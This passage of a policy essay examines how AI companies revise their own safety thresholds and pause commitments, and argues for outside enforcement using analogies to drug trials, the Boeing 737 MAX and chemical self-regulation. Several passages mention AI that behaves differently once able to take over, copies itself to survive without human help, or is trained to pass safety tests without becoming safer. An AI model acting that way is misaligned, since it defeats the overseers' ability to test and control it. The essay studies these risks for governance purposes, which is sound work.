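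The consequences of crossing a threshold are correspondingly mild. The policy calls for unusually ambitious security research, systematic tests of the models' alignment, and logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for signs of trouble. It also requires outside review if the Risk Report is heavily redacted. Anthropic must pause only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon reach the same point.

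On 30 November Anthropic delayed the training of its next model. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This was a real tightening, but its chief executive, Amodei, announced it in an essay rather than under the policy. He described the measures as first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he did not specify what evidence would convince it.

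### Four tests

A revision looks more like learning if new evidence about risk prompted it, the company followed a procedure it had set beforehand, and an outsider reviewed the change before it took effect. It also looks more like learning if the same kind of evidence could have led the company to tighten the rule. A company that only ever loosens its rules is probably responding to their cost rather than to evidence about risk.

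Evidence about risk gives little support for removing the pause commitment. Anthropic gave three reasons: it could not show clearly whether its models had crossed thresholds, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. Only the first concerns risk, and it favours more caution, because the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. The other two concern what governments would do and what one company could manage alone. Karnofsky's evidence that the rule distorted staff judgement deserves some weight, though it concerned the effects of the rule rather than the models.

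Anthropic's record on procedure is mixed. It published the new policy, listed the changes and explained them at length, as it had promised to do with any revision. But the old policy also had an escape clause, which applied only if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless competitors moved on, "has not yet arisen". It instead used its general power to rewrite the policy. That power had no such condition, which made the escape clause largely unnecessary.

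Williams and Freund reviewed the change in detail, but after it had taken effect. They could comment on it publicly but could not have delayed it.

Anthropic's record suggests that the evidence could have led to the opposite decision. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that its models had crossed a biological threshold, so it added safeguards. In February 2026 it was finding it hard to rule out that they had crossed a research threshold, and it removed the threshold. The uncertainty was similar, but the safeguards needed in 2025 were feasible and those that lay ahead in 2026 were not. By these tests the change was mainly a retreat, though Anthropic explained it openly and others could learn something from it about how much a single company can promise.

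The July 2026 revision of the research threshold is harder to judge. Anthropic attributed it to "issues that have come up in discussion", so it resolved a puzzle about definitions rather than responding to new measurements. But Anthropic also narrowed the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date on which METR thought the company's models might already have crossed it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, TheZvi expects that if a leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way, the developer will modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. He would like companies to honour thresholds even when they think a case should not count.

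But Anthropic declared four months later that the narrowed threshold had been met, which suggests that it hadn't narrowed the threshold to avoid the declaration. The wording also lets the company act on the acceleration it expects before it shows up in its data, so the rule can trigger early. The change therefore seems to have been an honest attempt to say what the company had meant. The declaration would be stronger evidence of good faith if crossing the threshold had required a substantial sacrifice.

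Outside review improved over the same period, though largely through agreements between Anthropic and METR. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it redacted nothing. For the November reviews, METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

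### Keeping the promises that remain

Critics can at least compare a revised policy with the old one. A company can also fall short of its policy without revising it. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four such cases from its policy's first year. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. It judged that none of the four cases posed more than minimal risk. It began tracking the gaps in its tests and responded to the delay by doubling the interval between rounds, arguing that rushed tests were worse.

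The ASL-3 safeguards, the main success of the voluntary approach, had a longer lapse. The second Risk Report disclosed that a classifier had an eleven-month gap, which the company had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security findings. As a result, Anthropic raised its past estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". The new reporting requirement worked in that it made the gap public, but only after nearly a year.

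However, Anthropic has met some of its Roadmap goals early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a plan to build an automated system that could find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. The company had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by January 2027. It compared the system with the bug bounty itself, as the Roadmap allows, over several months of 2026 and declared the goal complete on 6 October.

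The most systematic study of whether companies keep voluntary commitments covers eight earlier ones, which leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023 on matters such as testing, information sharing and the security of model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was a little over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

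These scores measure what companies disclose, so a company that guarded its weights well and told nobody would score zero. That limits what the study shows about conduct. But the lack of disclosure is also a fair criticism of the commitments, since the public cannot rely on a commitment if it cannot find out whether the company has kept it. The researchers concluded that companies should disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

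TheZvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a related criticism from Nathan Calvin at the advocacy group Encode. Anthropic was the first company to write a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy to meet its legal obligations, and by Calvin's account this weaker document has no binding provisions on internal use of models. A company with two such documents can keep its more ambitious promises in the main policy, which it is freer to change. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticism by listing expensive decisions that Anthropic had made for safety, including aggressively filtering biological content and delaying Mythos.

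Michael Dickens proposed a different check on drifting standards in *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* (2025). People would act as if they had written if-then commitments some years ago, and adopt whatever safeguards they would have demanded then for the capabilities that models have now. This is meant to catch standards that slip too gradually for any single revision to reveal the change. An ability that sounded alarming before any model had it can seem ordinary once a product has it and nothing terrible has happened.

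Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require the ASL-3 standard, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would only prompt further tests. Dickens's rule would have kept the original trigger. The people who revised the policy were not in a good position to tell whether the first worry was mistaken, as OpenAI now thinks its worry about GPT-2 was, or whether they had merely become used to the idea. Keeping the trigger would have been wasteful in the first case and valuable in the second.

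## The case that iteration needs a stopping rule enforced from outside

When a company loosens its own stopping rule, outsiders have to decide whether to trust its judgment when it wrote the rule or its judgment now. Ulysses's crew faced a similar problem after he had them tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his students how the crew know which Ulysses to trust when he later orders them to untie him.

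People who want an outsider to enforce the stop side with the earlier Ulysses. Their argument can start from the iterative view itself:

1. Learning from failure is safe only if serious failures lead to a stop.
2. The stops that matter most are expensive for the developer.
3. The developer's reasons to continue are strongest just when such a stop is due.
4. A rule that the developer can waive at that moment gives nobody else any assurance.
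5. So someone other than the developer must be able to enforce the stop.

This argument combines claims from different people, none of whom defends all of it in this form. OpenAI accepts something close to the first premise when it promises to slow or stop if it cannot make a system safe enough. Karnofsky gave evidence for the second premise when he described protections that Anthropic could hardly have built in time without pausing, perhaps for years. The Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* argued in 2024 that the profit motive can erode safety practices even at well-meaning companies, and that companies can break voluntary commitments "without serious repercussions".

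In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith says that if a private company is going to take a meaningful risk of killing everyone, the law should forbid it to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear safety standards. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself.

### Why a good plan may not survive

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when someone makes it but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of houses on a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built there, and nobody would build there if they were sure the government would never pay for dams. But once the houses exist, the dams are worth their cost. Everybody can foresee this, so people build on the plain and the government then builds the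 dams.

The government in this story is neither short-sighted nor badly informed. Let *S* be social welfare, *x*₁ and *x*₂ what people do in two successive periods, and *π*₂ the government's policy in the second. A government that waits until the second period to decide has to take *x*₁ as given, because the houses are already standing. It chooses the policy at which

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

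The best plan also counts how the expected policy changes what people do in the first period:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The two policies agree only if the added term is zero, for example because the prospect of dams does not affect where people build.

A developer's stopping rule has the same weakness if staff and investors expect the developer to waive it. Suppose Northgate, from the earlier example, could spend 4 units on a safeguard that its next model will need. If the safeguard is missing when the model crosses the threshold, Northgate can halt alone, which costs it 10, or waive its rule and continue, at an expected cost of 2.5. Everyone at Northgate expects it to waive the rule, so nobody spends the 4. If a regulator were certain to enforce the halt, Northgate would build the safeguard and the halt would never happen. Any chance of enforcement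 above 20 percent is enough to make building the safeguard cheaper than going without it.

An enforceable rule can therefore do much of its good before anyone enforces it, but only if the developer can build the safeguard. If nobody knows how to build it, the rule just leads to the halt.

People can deal with time inconsistency by giving up their later freedom to choose, which Elster (2000) calls precommitment or self-binding in *Ulysses Unbound*. He quotes Spinoza's observation that Ulysses relied on his comrades, who refused to untie him despite his orders and threats, and whom he thanked afterwards. A developer that can rewrite its own safety framework is like a Ulysses whose crew unties him when he asks.

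Elster's *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) reports that he once thought of constitutions mainly as self-binding, but changed his mind after the historian Jens Arup Seip told him that in politics people only ever try to bind others. Elster found this too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He pointed out that Ulysses not only had himself tied to the mast but also put wax in the rowers' ears. An AI company that asks for a law covering itself and its competitors is likewise trying to bind both itself and others. That is a reason to examine the details of its proposal, though a company that sincerely wanted to stop would also have to ask for such a law.

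An outside enforcer that ignores the developer's arguments can't be talked out of a good rule, but it also can't respond if the developer spots a danger in keeping to the rule. Karnofsky wanted it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making it hard to change any policy for any reason. A fixed rule can't distinguish good reasons from bad ones, but an outside body that listens to the developer's reasons might.

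As the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* notes of rules for policymakers, a binding rule can also require different responses to different circumstances, as long as it fixes those responses in advance. An if-then commitment already has this form.

### Stopping and learning

Stopping after a serious failure can hinder learning. Researchers test ideas about alignment on the models they have, and they can't find out how a stronger model fails if nobody may build one. Computer chips also keep improving during a halt, so when a long one ends, developers may be able to take a bigger step than they otherwise would have, and the iterative view depends on small steps.

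This is a serious objection to halting all AI development for years, but a weak one to stopping the activity that went wrong until someone understands why. When OpenAI interrupted its hacking tests for only three days in July, the repair missed the more important failure. A longer stop would hardly have delayed the science. Carlsmith favours restraint that applies again at each new level of capability, leaves room for safety research on real systems, and specifies how developers can get approval for the next step.

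Approval matters because waiting also does harm. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75 percent of people die each year, and that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is around 0.1 percent. Suppose a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would remove both dangers. Another year of delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whether one counts the survival of civilisation or the lives of people now alive. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. A rule that demanded something like a formal proof of safety could prolong a halt long after it had stopped doing any good.

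Stopping is most expensive for a developer that stops alone. A defender of voluntary commitments could rightly say that the companies therefore have a coordination problem and that stopping isn't inherently so expensive, but this is hardly an argument for leaving each company to decide by itself.

Williams and Freund argued that if a collective action problem was the obstacle to Anthropic's pause commitment, the company should, by its own logic, push for stronger regulation. They thought its efforts fell short of what that logic suggested, though they recognised that the political environment was difficult.

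Karnofsky suggested that regulators might conclude from the revision that "We can't leave this up to the companies," and he conceded that this was true. He expected some competitors to ignore a voluntary pause, but a law binds the companies it covers whether or not they agree to it.

Anthropic has since moved towards the position Williams and Freund thought it should take. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* stated that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments had to play a larger part. It also opposed any federal law that would override state laws on AI safety, unless it was at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

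### Reputation, staff and courts

The same ability often makes a model both dangerous and valuable. A model that can find weaknesses in software is useful to both the software's owner and an attacker. So a developer tends to reach a capability threshold for cyberattacks just when it has something new to sell and has already paid for the training. But concern among staff and the public may also peak then, and this may be enough to hold the developer to its stopping rule.

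One reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, who had worked on voluntary commitments in other industries, objected that companies do face consequences for breaking them. A company that breaks one looks hypocritical to its employees, the public and regulators. It may also be liable for deceptive advertising if it advertised a product as safe because of the commitment, and for misleading shareholders if its shares trade publicly. Large organisations also find it much easier to create teams and procedures than to get rid of them.

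These costs are real, but the lawsuits are already a form of outside enforcement, since they depend on a court's power to make the company pay. They also mostly punish misleading statements, so a company can often avoid liability by openly revising its commitment before it does what the old one forbade, as Northgate did when it raised its threshold to 20 percent.

Staff are in a better position to object, since they may know about a crossed threshold long before the public does. They can also resign, which hurts a company that depends on a few hundred researchers. Yet the employees who signed the 2026 letter on pacing AI asked the government for help, so they evidently did not think their own influence was enough. Public pressure is strongest after a visible disaster like the break-in at Hugging Face. It is likely to be much weaker when a model has crossed a threshold in a company's internal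 tests and nothing has happened yet.

A rule the developer can waive still gives some assurance. Anthropic built its ASL-3 safeguards under such a rule, and OpenAI stopped training for a time in 2026. But Karnofsky wrote that February that he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly because of such a policy, and the training pauses later in the year lasted weeks. A more defensible premise is that such a rule gives too little assurance about long and expensive stops. With that premise, the argument does not show that cheap safeguards need outside enforcement.

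### Officials in the grey zone

Regulators would see the same ambiguous tests as the developer and would usually know the model less well, so their decisions would not obviously be better.

One reason for outside enforcement is that an official can act on weaker evidence than a company needs. In the race example, Northgate does better by stopping alone only if the chance of harm is above 20 percent. Society would bear all 1,000 units of the harm and lose 10 from the halt, so it gains from the halt if the chance is above 1 percent. An official who cannot tell a 5 percent chance from a 20 percent chance can still decide, because both are above 1 percent. But if the evidence is compatible with anything from 0.1 to 5 percent, it doesn't settle the official's decision.

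For such cases, the rule has to specify in advance who must prove what. Carlsmith's version puts the burden on the developer, which may not proceed until it has made its case. Officials may then be too cautious, because they would take the blame for a catastrophe they had allowed, while few people would hear about a medicine that a halt had delayed by three years.

It may also be hard to find a truly independent outside reviewer. Karnofsky pointed out that many of Anthropic's employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review the company. He also worried that the company could not easily defend itself in public against an unreasonable reviewer, because the dispute would concern secret details. A government agency would not depend on employees' donations, but he doubted that agencies would want to comment publicly on a particular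 company's practices.

### Slow laws and quick orders

In an essay also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. He wrote that AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses in the several years that Congress can take to act.

Acting early is also a problem because people often cannot anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily, which Amodei called the Collingridge dilemma. Anthropic had seen a version of this in its own scaling policy. Amodei thinks a company that gives itself a fixed list of requirements for future models will very likely spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on requirements that matter little, and miss some of the biggest risks. The company can then change its list, but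 legislation is much harder to change.

Once a legislature has granted the power to order a stop, an official can use it within a day. A list of required safeguards goes out of date quickly, but the power to order a stop stays useful longer because no one has to know in advance how the developer should repair the model. An official who stops the wrong model can lift the order, whereas a mistaken requirement in a statute stays in force until the legislature changes it.

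Amodei himself concluded that it was time for binding regulation because the risks had become visible. He would let the government block a release or reverse one already made.

Legislators would still have to pass a law to enforce a stopping rule. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that any AI legislation from the new US Congress would have to survive the veto of a president whose administration prefers light regulation.

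The law would also have to cover what companies do before release. A power to block releases would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which came out of internal tests. US policy in June 2026 did not include even that power. AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) describes an executive order that asked developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release, but left them in control of what they built and when they released it. Amodei wanted the order to make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Mandatory tests before release would still come too late for a danger that arises inside the company.

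### Developers out of reach

A government can stop only the developers it can reach. If those are the careful ones, enforcement may give the lead to a more reckless developer, or to an authoritarian state that uses AI to entrench its power. Carlsmith takes this worry seriously and thinks discussions of AI safety have often been too unwilling to admit it.

Carlsmith gives some figures for how long a stop could last before others caught up. By one estimate, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been halving about every eight months. A rogue developer with a tenth of the computing power of a leader that had stopped would need a little over three halvings to catch up, or just over two years. With a hundredth, it would need about four and a half years. Progress might be slower during a stop because fewer people would be working on it, or faster because AI would be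 doing the research. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could hold a stop for at least a few years, and that these would be the most valuable years for safety research.

Such a coalition would have to include the United States and China, the two leading countries. According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic's own idea of a pause in 2026 depended on leading laboratories in several countries stopping together, subject to verification.

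Carlsmith does not think this is hopeless. Suppose a country believes the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first and 60 percent if its rival does. If the rival is rushing, the country has good reason to rush too. But suppose the chance falls to 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival holds back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, and winning the race may not be worth that. A country that had already bound its own companies by law would find it easier to convince its rival that it was holding back. But this would achieve nothing with a rival that did not believe in the danger.

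As a middle course, Carlsmith suggests that it might make sense to change the standard approved projects must meet if unapproved ones are catching up. This would amount to an escape clause that an outsider invokes. Anthropic and OpenAI reasonably worry about reckless competitors, but that does not mean they should decide when a competitor is reckless enough to invoke it.

### Abuse and neglect

A government that can stop a model can also threaten to stop it. It might use the threat against a company that criticised the president, or stop one company's model and spare its rival's. A halt alone is so expensive that even an unspoken threat could work.

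Amodei would limit the power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could speed up the others. He also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In the same essay, he proposes giving anyone facing government action access to AI at least as capable as whatever the government is using against them. He fears that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

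Carlsmith is less worried about an ordinary regulator than about a single national AI project, or one country enforcing restraint on the rest of the world through military dominance. The US aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could allow or halt development without controlling any models. He thinks the danger of abuse is greater with larger international bodies, and for these he mentions dividing oversight among several independent institutions, requiring transparency, and adding sunset clauses, which end a power after a set time. These protections seem worth having for a domestic regulator too, although a developer might wait for the regulator's power to lapse.

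An outside enforcer may be more likely to neglect its power than to abuse it. In Kydland and Prescott's example, the government itself gives in and builds the dams. If a country comes to rely on AI companies for economic growth and weapons, its officials will also find reasons to waive an expensive stop. Outside enforcement helps only if the enforcer has weaker reasons to continue than the developer does. A legislature could try to ensure this by giving the power to an agency, barring ministers from dismissing the agency's head over an unpopular order, and requiring the agency to publish its reasons whenever it lets a developer proceed past a threshold.

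### A stop that comes before the failure

The argument so far assumes that people survive the failure that leads to the stop. On the first-critical-try view, they might not, and then no one would be left to enforce the rule. The rule would have to take effect earlier, either by stopping developers well short of the dangerous capability or by forbidding the attempt.

A threshold has to trigger early enough to allow for the time enforcement takes. Suppose a dangerous ability, measured on an agreed scale, doubles every four months, and inspectors, officials and courts need eight months to get from a worrying test result to an effective stop. The ability quadruples in that time, so the threshold can be no higher than a quarter of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every two months, the threshold can be no higher than a sixteenth of that level, where it might catch many harmless models.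 An official who can order a temporary stop before hearing the developer's objections could set the threshold much closer to the dangerous level.

Such a threshold also needs a test that can measure how far away the danger is. Yudkowsky would doubt that any test could do this reliably, since a capable AI may behave differently once it is able to take over. Someone who shares that doubt has reason to prefer a prohibition. Carlsmith's rule is a prohibition that a developer can lift by making its case to a certifier, but if the certifier wrongly approves the critical attempt, the result is as fatal as if the developer had wrongly gone ahead alone. Outside enforcement removes a motive for misjudging the danger but doesn't provide the knowledge needed to judge it correctly.

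The strictest advocates of restraint would therefore stop almost all AI development indefinitely. Carlsmith thinks a worldwide ban would be hard to sustain for decades and that plans without a route to approval are less likely to win support. He allows that a simple ban might still be worth having, at least at first, if the danger were extreme and anything subtler proved too complicated.

### How far the premises go

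People who call for outside enforcement may want outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold, to have the power to stop the developer, or to write the thresholds as well. Each demand goes further than the one before, and the premises do not support all three equally.

The developer's stake in the result is almost enough reason on its own to require outside verification. Even someone who wants companies to keep the final decision can accept it, because staff, customers and the public can put pressure on a company only if they know what it has found. But verification does not guarantee that a company will stop. Southmere's board read an independent laboratory's alarming report and released the model anyway.

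The premises support giving an outside body the power to stop a developer, at least where the failure is serious and stopping is expensive. That power has to come with outside verification, since a developer that judges its own model can avoid every stop by finding that the model falls short of the threshold. The outside body also needs some control over changes that loosen the rule, or the developer can avoid a stop by rewriting it.

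None of this shows that the enforcer must be a government. A private body might be enough for a single company, if the company could neither overrule nor dissolve it. But that body could not make Southmere stop too, so Northgate would still be stopping alone.

The premises concern what happens once a rule exists, so they do not show that outsiders should write the thresholds. A developer could set its own thresholds, just as Ulysses himself gave the order to tie him up. One could extend the argument by adding that a developer will write a laxer rule if it knows that someone will enforce it. Northgate, for example, might publish a threshold of 40 percent instead of 10. Such loosening seems likely, given that Karnofsky came away from Anthropic's stricter policy wanting fewer, more achievable commitments.

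One could also argue that the people who bear a risk, most of whom are outside the company, should decide how much of it to accept. This claim is about who has the right to decide, and someone who accepts the whole iterative view could still reject this claim.

Outsiders could guard against lax rules without writing every threshold themselves. A legislature could set the level of risk that no developer may exceed, let each developer propose thresholds and tests to meet it, and have a regulator reject proposals that are too weak. Developers would still do most of the technical drafting, where their knowledge is most useful, but they would no longer decide how much risk other people face.

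## Who can order a stop in medicine, aviation and the chemical industry

Drug companies already work under an arrangement somewhat like this. A company that tests a new drug on people writes the plan for the trial, including the results that would end it early, but it usually has outsiders judge the results as they come in. Makers of aircraft, chemicals and driverless cars also learn from failures in use, and the four powers lie in different hands in each field:

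| Field | Writes the threshold | Judges whether it is crossed | Can order a stop | Can revise the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials, US | The company | An independent committee | The company or the drug regulator | The company, with outside review |
| Airliners, US | The regulator | The regulator, relying heavily on the manufacturer's data | The regulator | The regulator |
| Chemicals, under the US industry's own programme | The trade association, though each company sets its own targets | Each company | Each company | The trade association |
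| Driverless cars, California | The state regulator | The state regulator | The state regulator | The state regulator |

The fields differ in many other ways, so nobody can credit or blame the division of powers alone for what happened in them.

### A boundary fixed before the trial

A drug trial may run for years, and early results sometimes show that the drug is harming people, or that it works so well that it would be wrong to keep withholding it from the comparison group. The company behind the trial, called the sponsor, therefore convenes a data monitoring committee of independent experts to review the results while the trial is running. The committee cannot order a stop. Its main job is to recommend whether to continue, modify or stop the trial, as the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024) explains.

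Looking at the results repeatedly makes it more likely that a committee will mistake chance for a real effect. Researchers conventionally call a difference between two groups significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a committee looks at the results five times at equal intervals, planning to declare success the first time they pass the 5 percent test. The chance that it will wrongly declare success is about 14 percent. The chance would be about 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵) if each look used a fresh set of patients, but it is lower because each look includes all the patients from the earlier ones.

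The statistician Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that ten looks at a trial's data, each at the 5 percent level, give a nearly 20 percent chance of a false positive. According to *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, he also showed that a stricter threshold of 1.07 percent at each of the ten looks keeps the overall chance at 5 percent. A stopping boundary is a set of such thresholds, one for each look. Statisticians can calculate it only if they know how many looks there will be, so McPherson wanted the trial's plan to fix their number and timing. A sponsor that could keep adding looks at the 5 percent level would eventually get a positive result for a useless drug.

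A developer that may test a model until it passes has a similar advantage. Suppose a safety test flags a dangerous model 80 percent of the time, so the model passes a single run 20 percent of the time. If the developer may run the test up to three times and needs only one pass, the model passes 49 percent of the time (1 − 0.8³), assuming the results are independent. The real pass rate is probably between these two figures, because a test with a blind spot will tend to miss the same danger on every run.

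The remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance and count them all. If the developer must run the test exactly three times and pass at least twice, the dangerous model passes overall only about 10 percent of the time. The developer can still repair a model and test it again, as the iterative view recommends. But the judge should know how many earlier versions failed, since the developer may have trained the model to pass the test without making it safer.

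In many trials, the sponsor's staff don't know which patients received the drug, and only the monitoring committee compares the two groups, in closed session. This is another advantage of the committee, because the people with the most to gain from continuing the trial don't see the early results and so can't interpret them too hopefully.

Sponsors act on bad news from these committees even when doing so is very expensive. By December 2006, Pfizer had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug. That month, the board monitoring its main trial reported that 82 patients taking the drug had died, against 51 in a comparison group of the same size. Pfizer stopped the trial and abandoned the drug.

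US rules require a monitoring committee only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, according to *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) by the law firm Hall Render. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, is not binding, including its *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). But the FDA can halt a trial itself, and a company needs its approval to sell the drug. The FDA can also ask for the committee's minutes once the trial is over, according to Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*. A sponsor that ignored a warning would later have to explain why to the agency that decides whether it may sell the drug. So a committee that can only recommend may be enough, as long as a regulator with enforcement power can find out what it recommended.

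### The regulator that waited

Wildeford gave aviation as his example of voluntary standards that grew into regulation. The aviation regulator now holds all four powers, but the Boeing 737 MAX shows that this doesn't guarantee a timely stop.

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused flight software called MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. Eight days later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond. Boeing began to redesign the software.

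In early December, FAA staff estimated that if the directive stayed in force but nobody fixed MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people, according to the House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft. The agency expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more, which brought the fleet to 387. On 10 March 2019, one operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed, killing everyone on board.

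The estimate is less damning than it sounds because it covered three decades and a much larger fleet. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Some 350 aircraft flying from December until the expected fix in July would total about 200 aircraft-years, so the estimate implied a roughly 2 percent chance of another crash before the fix. Officials who thought in these terms may not have felt reckless.

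However, the estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS malfunctioned. If one in 10 would fail, the chance of another crash before July would have been close to 20 percent. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result.

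Key FAA staff had also not known enough about how and when the software would activate, and Boeing's briefings had played down its importance, according to a watchdog's report described in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. The FAA began asking detailed questions in January 2019, nearly 20 months after the aircraft entered service. In a draft review that February, it found that Boeing had complied with the regulations.

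After the second crash, the FAA took only three days to ground the aircraft. The Jerusalem Post's *US engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* reports that some FAA engineers recommended grounding it because the two crashes looked similar, but officials decided against it. By 12 March regulators in China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded it. That evening the FAA said that its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The regulators all knew roughly the same facts and had the same kind of power, but the FAA wanted evidence that the aircraft was dangerous before grounding it, while the others were apparently unwilling to let it fly until they had better evidence that it was safe.

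On the morning of 13 March 2019, Boeing staff showed the FAA's head of safety that the two 737 MAX aircraft had moved in similar ways before they crashed. They also told him that investigators had found a part at the crash site whose position meant MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, could have been active. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon. The regulator had the power to order a stop, but used it only when the company it regulated brought the evidence.

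The Transportation Department's inspector general later asked the FAA to document how it makes such decisions and to revise its method of estimating risk, HSToday reported. Both changes would bring the agency's practice closer to that of a drug trial, where the sponsor and the committee know before the first patient enrols which results should lead to a stop.

Once the grounding began, it was hard to end early. The FAA, working with Boeing, foreign regulators and independent panels, identified seven safety issues behind the two crashes, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022). The grounding was still in force after 18 months. By then Boeing had found rags and tools in the fuel tanks of stored aircraft, and some bundles of electrical wire had turned out to be too close together. Boeing asked to leave the wiring as it was, and the FAA refused. A company that could end its own stop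 might well have resumed flights with the wiring unchanged.

### Promises without a penalty

In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and in the following years the American public lost confidence in the chemical industry as a whole. The US industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt it, and its codes covered more than 100 management practices. But each company chose its own targets for cutting pollution, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

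It is easier to check whether this worked than whether AI companies' safety frameworks work, because US law required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox (2000) used these reports in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* to study 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type of production, measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction, and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

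Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began and improved more slowly afterwards. After the researchers controlled for lasting, unmeasured differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about saying the programme did harm, and more confident that it had not made members improve faster. Members might also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more honestly than other companies.

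Chemical companies' toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. But after 1990 non-members began cutting their emissions faster, while members continued at their earlier pace. Lenox attributed the industry's long-term improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

The programme may even have weakened the public pressure that was supposed to replace penalties. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry set up the programme. That helps careful companies, but it also means that the industry had less to lose from carelessness.

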